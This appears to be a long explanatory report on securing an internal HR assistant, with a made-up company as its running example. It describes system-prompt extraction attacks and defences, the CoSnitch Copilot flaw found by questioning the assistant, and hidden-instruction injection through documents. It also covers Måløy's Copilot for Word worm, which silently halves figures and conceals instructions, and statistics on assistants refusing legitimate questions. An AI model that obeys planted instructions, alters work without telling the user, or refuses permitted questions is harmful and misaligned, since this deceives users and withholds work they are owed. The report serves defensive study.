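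The table lists three invented answers to that question. In each row, about 553 of the leaking applications had a prohibition and 511 did not.

| Supposed share of the 136 safe applications with a prohibition | Leak rate with a prohibition | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 82% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |

Prohibitions seem to do harm in the top row, make no difference in the middle row, and help considerably in the bottom row. Outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth, because the researchers couldn't read the safe applications' prompts. Even with those prompts, the comparison would be unreliable, because developers who write prohibitions may also have more valuable prompts or attract more determined testers.

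However, the survey does show that most applications in the sample that had a prohibition still leaked under this set of requests. Even if all 136 safe applications had one, which is the most favourable case possible, 553 of the 689 applications with a prohibition leaked, or 80%.

### Attention drift

To find the reason, Yang and colleagues measured attention in three small open-weight models as they generated answers. They tested each model on every combination of 10 system prompts, 100 prohibitions and 200 extraction requests, for a total of 200,000 cases per model.

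Attention is the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For the token it is about to write, the model computes a list of numbers *q*, called the query. Every token already in the context has a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. With all the keys in a table *K* and all the values in a table *V*, the calculation is

$$\text{Attn}(q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

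Multiplying *q* by a token's key gives that token a score, which is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing the score by the square root of *d_k*, the number of entries in a key, keeps it in a manageable range. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. The model multiplies each token's value by its share and adds up the results.

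In the following invented example, a prohibition and a user's request have two tokens each.

| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, token 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 21% |
| Prohibition, token 2 | −2 | 0.14 | 1% |
| Request, token 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 57% |
| Request, token 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 21% |

The request's best score is only one point higher than the prohibition's, yet the request receives 78% of the attention. Negative scores add little attention, so a text whose tokens mostly score below zero gets most of its share from the few that score above zero.

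For each case, Yang and colleagues divide the average attention per prohibition token by the sum of that average and the average per request token. In the example, this ratio is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.39), or 0.22. The ratio tended to be lower when the model revealed its prompt than when it refused, and the difference was already visible at the first token of the answer. They call this shift of attention from the prohibition to the request "attention drift".

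Yang and colleagues then traced where in the calculation the difference arises. The model's internal representations of the rule and the user's request were about equally strong, and the keys gave the request only a slight lead. A clear gap appeared in the attention scores. They attribute this gap to the query, which reflects what the model is about to write. Because the model is about to reply to the user, the query tends to match the user's message better than it matches a general rule near the top of the context. Softmax then widened the gap sharply.

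Their own approximation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let ρ be the share of a text's tokens with scores of zero or more, and μ the average of those scores. The attention that a request token receives, relative to a prohibition token, is then roughly

$$\frac{a_{\text{request}}}{a_{\text{prohibition}}} \approx e^{\,\mu_{\text{request}}-\mu_{\text{prohibition}}}\times\frac{\rho_{\text{request}}}{\rho_{\text{prohibition}}}$$

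For successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues report average scores of 0.727 and 0.631, and shares of 3.58% and 3.31%. The formula gives 1.10 × 1.08, or about 1.2, for Llama and about 1.6 for Mistral 7B. These leads are modest, but the real gap may be wider because averages don't show the few very high scores that softmax weights most heavily. Still, the published averages better explain some preference for the request than the near-total neglect of the prohibition in the researchers' illustrated example.

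### Correlation and intervention

Attention drift correlates with leaking but may not cause it. A model that is already going to comply will naturally attend to the request, so low attention to the prohibition could be a result of compliance. Some requests might also attract attention and cause leaks for separate reasons. Attention share is also an incomplete measure of a token's influence, because a token with a large share but a small value vector contributes little to the answer.

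Yang and colleagues provide better evidence through an intervention, a defence called AREA (attention re-anchoring), which places eight trainable lists of numbers immediately after the prohibition. These lists, known as a soft prompt, take up the places of tokens but don't correspond to words. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the lists, to reduce three penalties at once.

- The attention penalty is −log(*A*_def / *A*_usr), where the two quantities are the average attention to the prohibition's tokens and to the user's, measured at the first token of the answer. If the prohibition gets a quarter as much attention as the user's message, the penalty is log 4, or 1.39. It falls to zero when the two are equal.
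- The behaviour penalty applies to 20 sample extraction requests. It is low when the model answers them with the fixed refusal sentence that the prohibition contains.
- The usability penalty applies to 200 harmless questions. It grows as the model's choice of words departs from what it would have written without the defence.

AREA cut leakage heavily on all three models. This doesn't prove the attention account, because AREA also trains the model to refuse, which might have been enough by itself. Yang and colleagues therefore removed one penalty at a time on Llama 3.1 8B. Leakage rose when they removed the attention penalty, and somewhat more when they removed the behaviour penalty. Eight untrained lists gave almost no protection, so merely inserting something between the prohibition and the request doesn't explain the effect.

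This makes it likely that attention to the prohibition is one cause of resistance, at least in that model. It doesn't establish the paper's claim that attention drift is the root cause of leaking, because the part of the training not directly related to attention mattered more. A stricter test would raise only the attention share during an attack and check whether the model then refused.

### Defences compared

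Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench to compare defences. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction requests for each model, and about 5,000 harmless questions that match the prompts' tasks. The harmless questions matter as much as the attacks, because without them a defence that makes the assistant useless would get an excellent score.

One defence adds a sentence to the system prompt forbidding the model to reveal it. Variations on this put meaningless text around the prompt, offer a decoy prompt for attackers to steal, or limit how many words the model may quote. PromptKeeper checks the answer instead. It calculates the probability the model assigned to its own words and has the model write a new answer if that figure falls outside the range for normal answers.

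PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the text of the system prompt from the context, so it is no longer there for the model to copy. PromptObfuscation replaces the text with a soft prompt, trained to make the model behave as it did with the original. SysVec feeds learned numbers into the model's middle layers for the same purpose.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Leakage and usefulness are the judge's ratings from 1 to 10. Consistency, on the same scale, measures how closely answers to harmless questions match those of the undefended model. A good defence scores low on leakage and similarity and high on usefulness and consistency.

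| Defence | Leakage | Embedding similarity | Usefulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prohibition | 6.14 | 0.68 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Decoy prompt | 6.20 | 0.72 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Limit on quotation | 7.09 | 0.75 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 0.16 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 0.13 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

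With the written prohibition, the assistant stays useful but leaks a great deal. The comparison doesn't include an undefended assistant, so it is unclear how much the prohibition helps. PromptKeeper reduced leakage to about 2.5 on Llama 2 and Mistral but reduced it little on the model used in this comparison, and it made all three less useful. Yang and colleagues blame its assumption that normal answers are statistically similar. Answers to open-ended questions vary widely, so PromptKeeper mistakes many of them for leaks and has the model rewrite them.

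The learned replacements stop nearly all leakage, but they can lose important rules from the system prompt. They are trained on only a sample of questions, and a long prompt contains rules that the sample never touches. In Calder Freight's case, the soft prompt might well reproduce the helpful tone and lose the rule on citations. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they built three working agents on a newer model, Qwen3-30B. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent with a short persona prompt, but it did badly with a long list of rules and was unreliable in an agent that had to search a knowledge base. With AREA, all three agents behaved much like their undefended versions, presumably because the original text was still in the context.

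The main results come from small, old models. Llama 2 is from 2023, the other two are from 2024, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found the same ranking, but those models are also from 2024 and 2025. HiddenLayer's results for firmly worded rules suggest that a current commercial model would probably follow a written prohibition more often. However, the applications in the survey leaked even though they ran on commercial platforms with models trained for safety.

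Calder Freight rents its model and couldn't install AREA, because soft prompts enter the model as numbers and most commercial interfaces accept only text. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender is the platform, with access to the model's parameters. For the three agents, they had to convert the soft prompts into ordinary tokens because the software accepted nothing else. The platform would also have to train a new soft prompt for every system prompt, which took about nine minutes each on a single high-end processor for the small models. SysVec and PromptObfuscation took between 12 and 39 minutes.

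Other defences have also performed well, each in its own tests. *ProxyPrompt* (2025) replaces the system prompt with a proxy that keeps the assistant working but gives an attacker nothing usable if it leaks. Tested on 264 combinations of model and prompt, it protected 94.70% of the prompts, compared with 42.80% for the next-best defence. These figures count protected prompts, so they cannot be compared with LeakBench's average ratings. *PSM* (2025), short for prompt sensitivity minimisation, is more practical for companies that rent their model, because it only adds plain text to the system prompt, which any interface accepts. It uses a language model to search for protective wording and keeps only wording that leaves normal answers largely unchanged. However, this wording is still an instruction that the model can fail to follow.

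### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of requests overstates how well a defence works, because real attackers learn from refusals. Attackers are slowed down when extracting a system prompt because they cannot check the result against the original, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a poem can see whether it wrote one. A decoy prompt might therefore fool an attacker. This protection is limited, since anyone can repeat a request ten times and look for consistent answers, as the researchers did in their survey.

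Yang and colleagues tested AREA against attackers with varying amounts of feedback. First they had GPT-5.4 write requests aimed at AREA's mechanism, for example by burying the request under a long harmless text or by forbidding the fixed refusal. Leakage on Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 with no defence. Next, a language model rewrote its requests over 100 rounds of five attempts each, using only the visible replies as feedback. Leakage rose slowly but remained low.

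In the last test, the researchers gave the attacker an advantage that no real attacker has by using the true system prompt to select the closest attempts after each round. By round 90, or 450 attempts, embedding similarity had reached about 0.67, roughly what a written prohibition alone scored on LeakBench. The judge's rating rose much less. The researchers read the answers and found mostly paraphrases and general descriptions of the prompt, with little exact text. AREA therefore seems to protect the prompt's wording better than its substance. That would suit a developer who fears copying, but it is less useful to an operator who fears that users will learn the rules and work around them.

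### Refusals that explain too much

Leaking the substance of hidden information can be enough for a serious attack. *CoSnitch*, published by the security company Varonis on 18 August 2026, describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Varonis researchers asked Copilot whether a link could make it run a request without any user action beyond the click. Copilot replied that this was impossible, so they asked why and questioned each explanation it gave. In its answers, Copilot described an undocumented feature that had once allowed this, along with the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. The researchers tried the feature, and it worked.

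They combined it with other weaknesses. If a victim clicked a prepared link, Copilot could read messages from a connected email account and send their contents to an outside server without the victim noticing. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fixes on the day of publication. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

The conversation contained no copied system prompt, so a check for the prompt's wording would have found nothing. The information might have come from hidden instructions, from documentation that Copilot retrieved, or from its training, and Varonis doesn't establish which. Varonis sells data-security products and has an interest in making the technique, which it calls "meta-hacking", sound important. But patient questioning of this kind needs no special skill and could work on other assistants.

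It is also hard to forbid an assistant from explaining its safeguards. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop doing so, but admits that nobody outside the company knows. If that were the whole fix, it would be another written prohibition. Disabling the undocumented feature would be much safer, because the explanation would then be useless.

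The case gives operators a reason to keep refusals short. Calder Freight's fixed refusal sentence reveals almost nothing, whereas Yang and colleagues noticed that models without the behaviour penalty wrote explanatory refusals that overlapped with the system prompt. But a single fixed sentence doesn't tell honest users why they were refused. An employee who asks about a colleague's dispute deserves to know whether the subject is confidential or merely outside the assistant's remit.

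### Secrecy or design for disclosure

Since no defence is reliable, some security specialists advise operators to stop treating the system prompt as a secret. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its 2025 list of risks, gives this advice and adds that operators should not use the prompt as a security control or put passwords and similar data in it.

In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications, which draws on thousands of real incidents. The entry that used to cover only the system prompt now covers any hidden operational context and is called "Hidden Context Exposure", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. It has moved from seventh place to eighth. Prompt injection is still first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

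The wider scope of the new category matters for assistants that retrieve documents. SecureFlag, a company that trains developers in security, explains the category in *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*. The page counts retrieved policy text and tool descriptions as hidden context, alongside the system prompt, and advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it. SecureFlag rates a leak as informational if the context contained no secrets or security logic, but says it can be critical if the context held passwords or the application relied on secrecy to decide who may do what.

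Yang and colleagues place more value on secrecy. They regard the system prompt as intellectual property, and if an assistant consists of little else, a leak gives competitors the product. Leaked rules can also help with a further attack. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers could use what they learned from the prompt of Windsurf, a programming assistant, to misuse a poorly protected tool and copy confidential configuration files. In response to the survey, Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four platforms assigned no formal rating.

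The Windsurf case supports the other side just as well, because properly protecting the tool would have kept the files safe. The same objection broadly applies to the security argument for secrecy. Hiding a weakness helps by slowing attackers, but an operator who relies on this has less reason to fix the weakness. The commercial argument is stronger, because a copied prompt does damage even when every tool and document is secure.

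Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024, so its safeguards cannot depend on keeping those prompts secret. Publishing a prompt also removes the reason to refuse harmless questions about it. OpenAI's early instruction-hierarchy model became more likely to refuse such questions.

An internal assistant such as Calder Freight's has no product to protect, so its department could post most of the system prompt on the staff intranet after checking the contents. The last three items in this table are invented examples of what a busy administrator might add to the prompt.

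| Item | Harm if it leaks | Where it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Role and approved subjects | None; users need to know them | System prompt |
| Fixed refusal and citation rule | Very little | System prompt |
| Key to the payroll system | Severe | The application's secret store, out of the model's reach |
| Rule that contractors may not see the staff handbook | Little, if the permission filter also enforces it; serious, if nothing else does | Permission filter |
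| Names of employees with open disputes | Severe | Restricted documents, or nowhere near the assistant |

The rule about contractors is the easiest to get wrong because it works in a demonstration. The assistant declines to quote the handbook, and nobody notices that the handbook passages are still in the context of every contractor who asks about leave. The passages are there with or without the rule, and only the permission filter can keep them out.

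The department might still keep a one-sentence prohibition in the prompt. It will deter users who are merely curious, and on LeakBench it did less damage to answers to harmless questions than any of the stronger defences did. The prohibition should be narrow enough that the assistant can still tell a new employee which subjects it can answer questions about. Retrieved passages need a different kind of protection, because no company can publish its whole knowledge base to avoid a leak. Their protection depends on who may read and change the documents.

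## How an assistant is kept to its approved subjects

Calder Freight's assistant gives the same refusal sentence whether a user asks about an unapproved subject, an approved subject on which the company has written nothing, or something in a document the user is not allowed to read. The operator needs to distinguish these cases because they have different remedies.

### One refusal, three reasons

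| Question | Why there is no answer | Control that should decide | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee wants help with his daughter's chemistry homework. | The subject is not approved. | A domain check, before the search | A list of the approved subjects |
| Dana asks whether she gets paid leave to foster a child. | Leave is approved, but no document mentions fostering. | The grounding rule, after the search | "I found nothing I can show you on this", with a contact at the personnel desk |
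| A contractor asks how much parental leave permanent staff get. | The answer is in the staff handbook, which he may not read. | The permission filter | The same reply as Dana's |

The permission filter removes the handbook passages before the model writes an answer, so the model can't distinguish the contractor's question from Dana's. Both are on an approved subject, with no passages to support an answer. The application can still identify which control stopped each question, and it should log the reason even if both users see the same words. Ten unanswered questions about fostering suggest that the department should write a policy, while ten from contractors who can't open the site rules suggest a mistake in the permissions.

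Early failures of public chatbots show what weak limits on subjects and behaviour can lead to. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) cites this failure as a reason for the research. In January 2024, the parcel company DPD switched off part of its customer-service chatbot after a customer got it to swear and write a poem criticising the company.

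Those episodes were mainly embarrassing, but advice on the wrong subject can do more harm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how a clinical research platform works. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional rules. Calder Freight has a smaller version of this problem when employees ask its assistant about their tax returns.

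### A rule in the system prompt

The simplest control is a written instruction to answer only questions on a list of approved subjects and refuse all others. The model receives this instruction along with the question and applies it while writing the answer, so the operator has no separate decision to adjust.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep to such rules. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 imaginary assistants, including one for personnel questions, and tried 20 open-weight and six closed models in these roles. In English, each assistant received 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 exam questions, on subjects such as astronomy and law, that it should refuse. The researchers also used a language model to disguise the exam questions as routine work for each assistant. The table gives some of the English results.

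| Model | Legitimate questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

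GPT-4o mini refused more than 90% of both kinds of off-topic question, but it also turned away more than a third of the legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues therefore combine the share of legitimate questions accepted, *A*, with the average refusal rate for the two kinds of off-topic question, *R*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero. Llama's 99.6% and 37.0% give 53.9%, whereas an ordinary average would give 68.3%.

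These models are more than a year old, and people are unlikely to ask a personnel assistant multiple-choice questions about astronomy. Disguising the questions also took deliberate effort, which a father asking about chemistry homework is unlikely to make. For honest users, the column for plain questions is the better guide, and the best models did well on those questions.

Lei and colleagues take the stricter view that an assistant has lost control if it answers a forbidden but harmless question. This seems excessive for chemistry homework, but one of their results partly supports it. After the personnel assistant had answered one disguised question, all five models tested were much less likely to refuse another. Llama's refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised questions and from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain ones. An operator that detects an off-topic answer could remove the exchange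 from the context before the next turn, so that it doesn't make later refusals less likely.

The wording of the rule matters, but a stricter prompt can make an assistant refuse more legitimate questions as well as more disguised ones. Lei and colleagues added paragraphs to their system prompts one at a time. With only the first paragraph, Mistral 24B answered 93% of the disguised questions and refused 9% of the legitimate ones. With all eight, it answered 23% and refused 28%. Much of the change came with the fifth paragraph, which in their published examples contains rules against manipulation.

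They also tried adding a short reminder of the system prompt after the user's question. Llama improved, answering only 14.6% of the disguised questions and refusing 1.7% of the legitimate ones. But the same reminder made Gemma 3 27B refuse 63% of legitimate questions, up from 26%. An operator can't know which effect to expect without testing the model it uses.

### A separate classifier

A classifier decides whether a question is on topic, in place of the model that writes the answer. It usually runs at the gateway, compares the question with a description of the assistant's job, and produces a label or a probability. The operator chooses how high the probability of being off-topic must be before the gateway refuses the question.

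*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, describes small classifiers trained on pairs of system prompts and questions to detect when a question is off-topic. An operator has no real questions before launch, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate more than two million pairs, half of them off-topic, and used about 17,000 of them for training and validation. Because the classifier learns how a question relates to a system prompt, it can in principle serve a new assistant without retraining.

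On 17,201 held-out pairs, the best classifier missed about 1% of off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate ones. GPT-4o with only a written rule missed 3% and refused about 6%. A cosine threshold between the question and the system prompt flagged about 1% of legitimate questions but missed 58% of off-topic ones. (The rates for legitimate questions follow from the published precision figures, if half the test pairs were off-topic.)

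Off-topic questions are far less common in ordinary use, so wrong refusals make up a larger share of all refusals. Suppose Calder Freight's assistant receives 1,000 questions a week, of which 50 are off-topic. A control that misses 3% of these and refuses 6% of legitimate questions will make 48 or 49 correct refusals and 57 wrong ones, so more than half of its refusals will be wrong. If both error rates were 1%, it would make about 50 correct refusals and nine or ten wrong ones.

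Real questions are also harder to classify than invented ones. *Fence* (2026) reports a test on 200 user questions, of which 46 were off-topic. The best classifier, a small model trained for the job, was right 76% of the time, while accepting every question would have been right 77% of the time. Macro F1, which gives the two classes equal weight, is a fairer measure than accuracy here. The trained classifier scored 0.66, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, and accepting everything would have scored about 0.44. The test is small, but the same method reached 0.92 on prompt injection, which suggests that recognising an attack is easier than deciding whether a harmless question is on-topic.

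Some newer classifiers take a written policy as input at run time, as *LPG* (2026) describes, so the operator can change the policy without retraining the classifier. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues use this approach at Uber in *Persona Guardrail* (2026). A language model checks each question before it reaches the assistant and each answer before it reaches the user. Its instructions can list permitted requests, forbidden requests, or both.

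A benchmark built to compare these options has 2,180 messages for four assistants that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Many of the off-topic messages are requests that one of the other assistants should accept. These are harder to detect than trivia because they sound like ordinary work. The results below leave out messages that mix permitted and forbidden requests.

| Instructions to the classifier | Off-topic messages let through | Attacks let through | Legitimate messages blocked |
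|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 42.7% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted requests | 16.7% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after studying errors | 6.5% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests | 85.5% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 3.2% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests works tolerably against attacks, which tend to resemble one another, but it can't cover every subject. Pal and colleagues conclude that a list of permitted requests is enough and that adding a list of forbidden ones doesn't help. However, the benchmark's labels come from the same list of permitted requests that the classifier uses, which favours that list. In practice, somebody has to write the list of permitted requests, and it will have gaps. Pal and colleagues' production system also keeps a shared list of known attacks.

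Uber reports that the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages in production and wrongly allows less than 2%. Uber's choice of model shows that it worried more about blocking legitimate questions than about allowing attacks. In its selection tests, the chosen model approved at least 99% of legitimate questions but let through 15% of attacks. A smaller model let through 11% of attacks but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate questions.

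### Training a model to stay on topic

Fine-tuning trains the assistant's own model to decide whether a question is within its approved subjects. Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as banking and health, and then insert questions that strayed from the assigned task. The target response to each stray question was a fixed refusal.

The trained model missed under 1% of invented distractions in a field it hadn't seen in training. Two experts then wrote harder ones for 20 banking conversations. The model answered 25% of these when it should have refused, down from 90% before training, and it refused 0.5% of legitimate turns. A version trained on conversations from a different language model answered 5% of the distractions but refused 3.3% of legitimate turns.

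The experts' distractions were harder because they stayed close to the subject. After an assistant has booked a flight to Miami, a request for a novel is plainly off-topic, but a question about Miami's beaches seems like a natural follow-up. Whether a flight-booking assistant should answer it is partly a matter of taste. Calder Freight has the same difficulty with pensions, because explaining the company scheme can easily lead into investment advice.

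Training can also make an assistant refuse fewer off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B on 2,000 questions, half of them off-topic, for ten imaginary assistants. The model's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 59.6% to 2.9%. They had generated the target answers to legitimate questions by running the model without a system prompt, so it may have learned to answer regardless of what the system prompt says.

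A lighter alternative is to adjust the model's internal numbers while it writes. In one test from *EnSToM* (2025), this cut wrong answers to distractions from 75% to 35% but raised wrong refusals from 2% to 14%. Calder Freight couldn't use this method because it rents its model and has no direct access to the internals.

### A minimum retrieval score

The application already computes how closely each passage matches the question, so it can refuse when the scores are too low. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that averages the cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved passages and refuses if the result is below 0.3. It also applies a threshold of 0.5 to the similarity between its answer and the passages.

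Suppose Calder Freight adopts the 0.3 threshold and retrieves three passages per question. One employee asks, "How much notice must my landlord give me in writing?" Another writes, "The stork is due in March. How long can I stay home?" The scores below are invented.

| Question | Three best scores | Average | Decision at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's notice | 0.46, 0.41, 0.36 | 0.41 | Admit |
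| The stork | 0.38, 0.24, 0.19 | 0.27 | Refuse |

The landlord question shares "notice" and "in writing" with the company's rules on leave and resignation. The stork question is about parental leave but uses almost none of the handbook's vocabulary. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would admit both questions, and raising it to 0.45 would refuse both. No threshold can admit the legitimate stork question and refuse the landlord question, because the landlord question scores higher.

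Using the highest score instead of the average would let the stork question through, at 0.38, but would still admit the landlord question. The highest score is probably the better choice even so, because an average penalises a question that a single passage answers completely. The operator must also set the threshold again after changing the embedding model, because the distribution of scores varies between models.

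A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the subject is not approved, that no document covers it, or that the permission filter has removed the relevant passages. If the application treats every low score as off-domain, it will tell Dana that fostering leave is outside the assistant's approved subjects. The score works better as a sign of missing support, after another control has determined whether the subject is approved.

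Unusual wording is more common among some groups of users than others. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) warns that controls on scope may wrongly refuse some groups more often, and recommends using representative questions to set thresholds. Under the written rules in Lei and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3 30B refused 15% of legitimate questions in English and 29% in Hindi. A haulage company whose drivers write in several languages should measure wrong refusals separately for each language.

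### The cost of strict limits, and the case for redirecting

People often combine subjects in one message. Dana might ask how much leave she gets and which pram to buy. Uber's classifier blocked 92.2% of messages that joined a permitted request to a forbidden one. If those blocks count as mistakes, its rate of wrong blocking rises from 3.6% to 17.1%. The travel assistant in *OffTopicEval* is instead told to ignore the unrelated part and answer the rest. That would suit Dana better, but blocking the whole message makes sense when the extra part is an attempt to obtain someone else's records.

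Urgent personal matters are a stronger reason for exceptions. An employee may write at two in the morning that her partner has threatened her and ask whether she can change her shift. A fixed reply sending her to a desk that opens at nine would be dreadful. The department could prepare a message with emergency numbers and the company's out-of-hours contact, and have the gateway send it whenever a question suggests danger. Someone who faked danger would get only a list of phone numbers, so this exception needn't weaken the other limits.

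Refusals can also reveal what they are meant to protect. If a driver asks about a colleague's dispute and the assistant replies that he isn't authorised to read the file, he learns that a file exists. The table at the start of this section therefore gives the same reply for a missing document and a forbidden one. As a result, someone who should have access but doesn't, such as a new member of the personnel department, can't tell from the reply that her permissions are wrong. The contact at the personnel desk can fix this after checking who she is.

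For most off-domain questions, redirecting is better than a bare refusal. It takes the operator little effort and helps the people whom a classifier has misjudged, who will be numerous if off-domain questions are rare. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that redirects when a question contains a forbidden term but seems to have a valid purpose. It extracts the relevant keywords, searches for related approved content, and offers reworded questions that the user can click. The employee who wrote about the stork might then see "How much parental leave can I take?" and get her answer. The search must also go through the permission filter, or the assistant might suggest a question about a file that the user wasn't supposed to know existed.

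## Instructions hidden in documents, and controls on sources

A domain check examines the user's question, so it can't stop an instruction that arrives with the documents. Suppose an insurer sends Calder Freight a brochure on its pension plan. Somebody at the insurer has added an instruction for assistants to act as the insurer's sales agent, and a clerk saves the file in the benefits folder. Later, Dana asks when she can start drawing her pension. Her question is innocent and on an approved subject, but it may still bring the insurer's instruction into the assistant's context.

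### From upload to answer

According to Mu and colleagues, planted text has to meet two conditions. The search must rank it among the top passages for somebody's question, and once in the context, it must override what the model would otherwise have written. In a working system, these conditions depend on a longer series of steps, and the operator can intervene at each one.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Control that can act |
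|---|---|---|
| Upload | A person or an automatic import puts the brochure where the assistant looks for documents. | Approved origins; a named owner who accepts the file |
| Text extraction | The software that turns the file into plain text keeps the planted line. | Removal of invisible text |
| Splitting | The line lands in a passage that also discusses pensions. | A scan of each finished passage |
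| Indexing | The passage becomes searchable before anyone has checked it. | Quarantine |
| Retrieval | The passage ranks high for a question that somebody asks, and that person may read it. | Permission filter; selection of relevant passages |
| Context | The model treats the line as an instruction. | Provenance label; training in the ranking of sources |
| Answer | The altered answer reaches Dana, and she believes it. | Output check; citations that she can follow |

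How the software splits a document into passages affects whether the search returns the hidden line. If the line sits alone in a passage, its embedding has little to do with pensions and the search will probably never return it. If it shares a passage with three paragraphs on retirement ages, the search returns the passage because of those paragraphs, along with the line. An attacker who doesn't know where the software splits the document can repeat the line throughout, but that makes it easier to notice.

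The attacker has to succeed at every step, but a document in the index gets a new chance with every relevant question. If the search returns the pension passage for 60 questions a week and the model follows the hidden instruction 5% of the time, one upload alters about three answers a week, or 156 a year. A user who talks the assistant out of its role usually affects only his own conversation, whereas the brochure can affect anyone who asks about pensions. Deleting the brochure later doesn't correct the answers that people have already acted on.

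### Text that people cannot see

A person may read a whole document without noticing instructions hidden in it. A Word or PDF file stores text together with directions for displaying it, such as colour, size and position. People see the displayed page, but extraction software usually keeps only the characters, because the models downstream take plain text. The model therefore receives white words on a white page as ordinary text. Hidden spreadsheet columns, comments, speaker notes and image descriptions can also carry text that a reader may not see.

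Attackers already plant instructions in web pages. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a survey by Khodayari and colleagues that covered 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Only about one address in 100,000 contained a planted instruction, so an assistant that reads a few hundred company documents is unlikely to encounter one by chance. The risk comes mainly from people who have a reason to target the company.

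An operator can remove invisible text during extraction, for example by turning each page into an image, reading it with character-recognition software, and comparing the result with the extracted text. The operator then drops any words that appear only in the extracted text or sends them to a person for review. This is slow, and it also catches legitimate hidden text, such as image descriptions written for blind employees. It also doesn't help against visible text. The insurer could put its line in the small print on page 14, where a clerk is unlikely to read it.

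### The Copilot for Word disclosure

*Context Collapse, Part 3*, by the researcher Håkon Måløy (En Klype Salt, July 2026), gives a full example of such an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, which drafts and edits documents from source files. In his scenario, an employee writing a financial report visits a compromised website, downloads a market analysis that contains hidden instructions, and gives it to Copilot as a source.

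The Hacker News reports that in Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure in the draft. It also copied the full set of instructions into the new report in white, eight-point type, and mentioned neither change to the user. Måløy found that Word strips out colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so the model received the white text as ordinary text. One part of the instructions told Copilot to change the figures, and the other told it to copy and conceal the instructions, presenting this as a requirement for tracking sources and keeping the document readable.

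He then removed the market analysis and asked Copilot to write a second-quarter report with only the altered first-quarter report as a source. Copilot halved the figures again and copied the instructions into the second report. For example, a true figure of £8 million that appeared as £4 million in the first report could appear as £2 million if the second report repeated it for comparison.

The employee may not need to choose the malicious file, because Copilot can also draw on sources that Microsoft's Work IQ software selects from the user's OneDrive storage. In one test it searched for a quarterly report, found the market analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and included it.

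Måløy calls the attack a worm and compares it with Morris II, an earlier demonstration in which planted text spread between email assistants. The attack is less independent than the word "worm" implies, since it spreads only when a person starts a new draft or edit. But many companies base each quarter's report on the last one, so they would do this without prompting from the attacker.

Microsoft had plenty of time to respond. Måløy first offered a 90-day period before publication, and then extended it twice.

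| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
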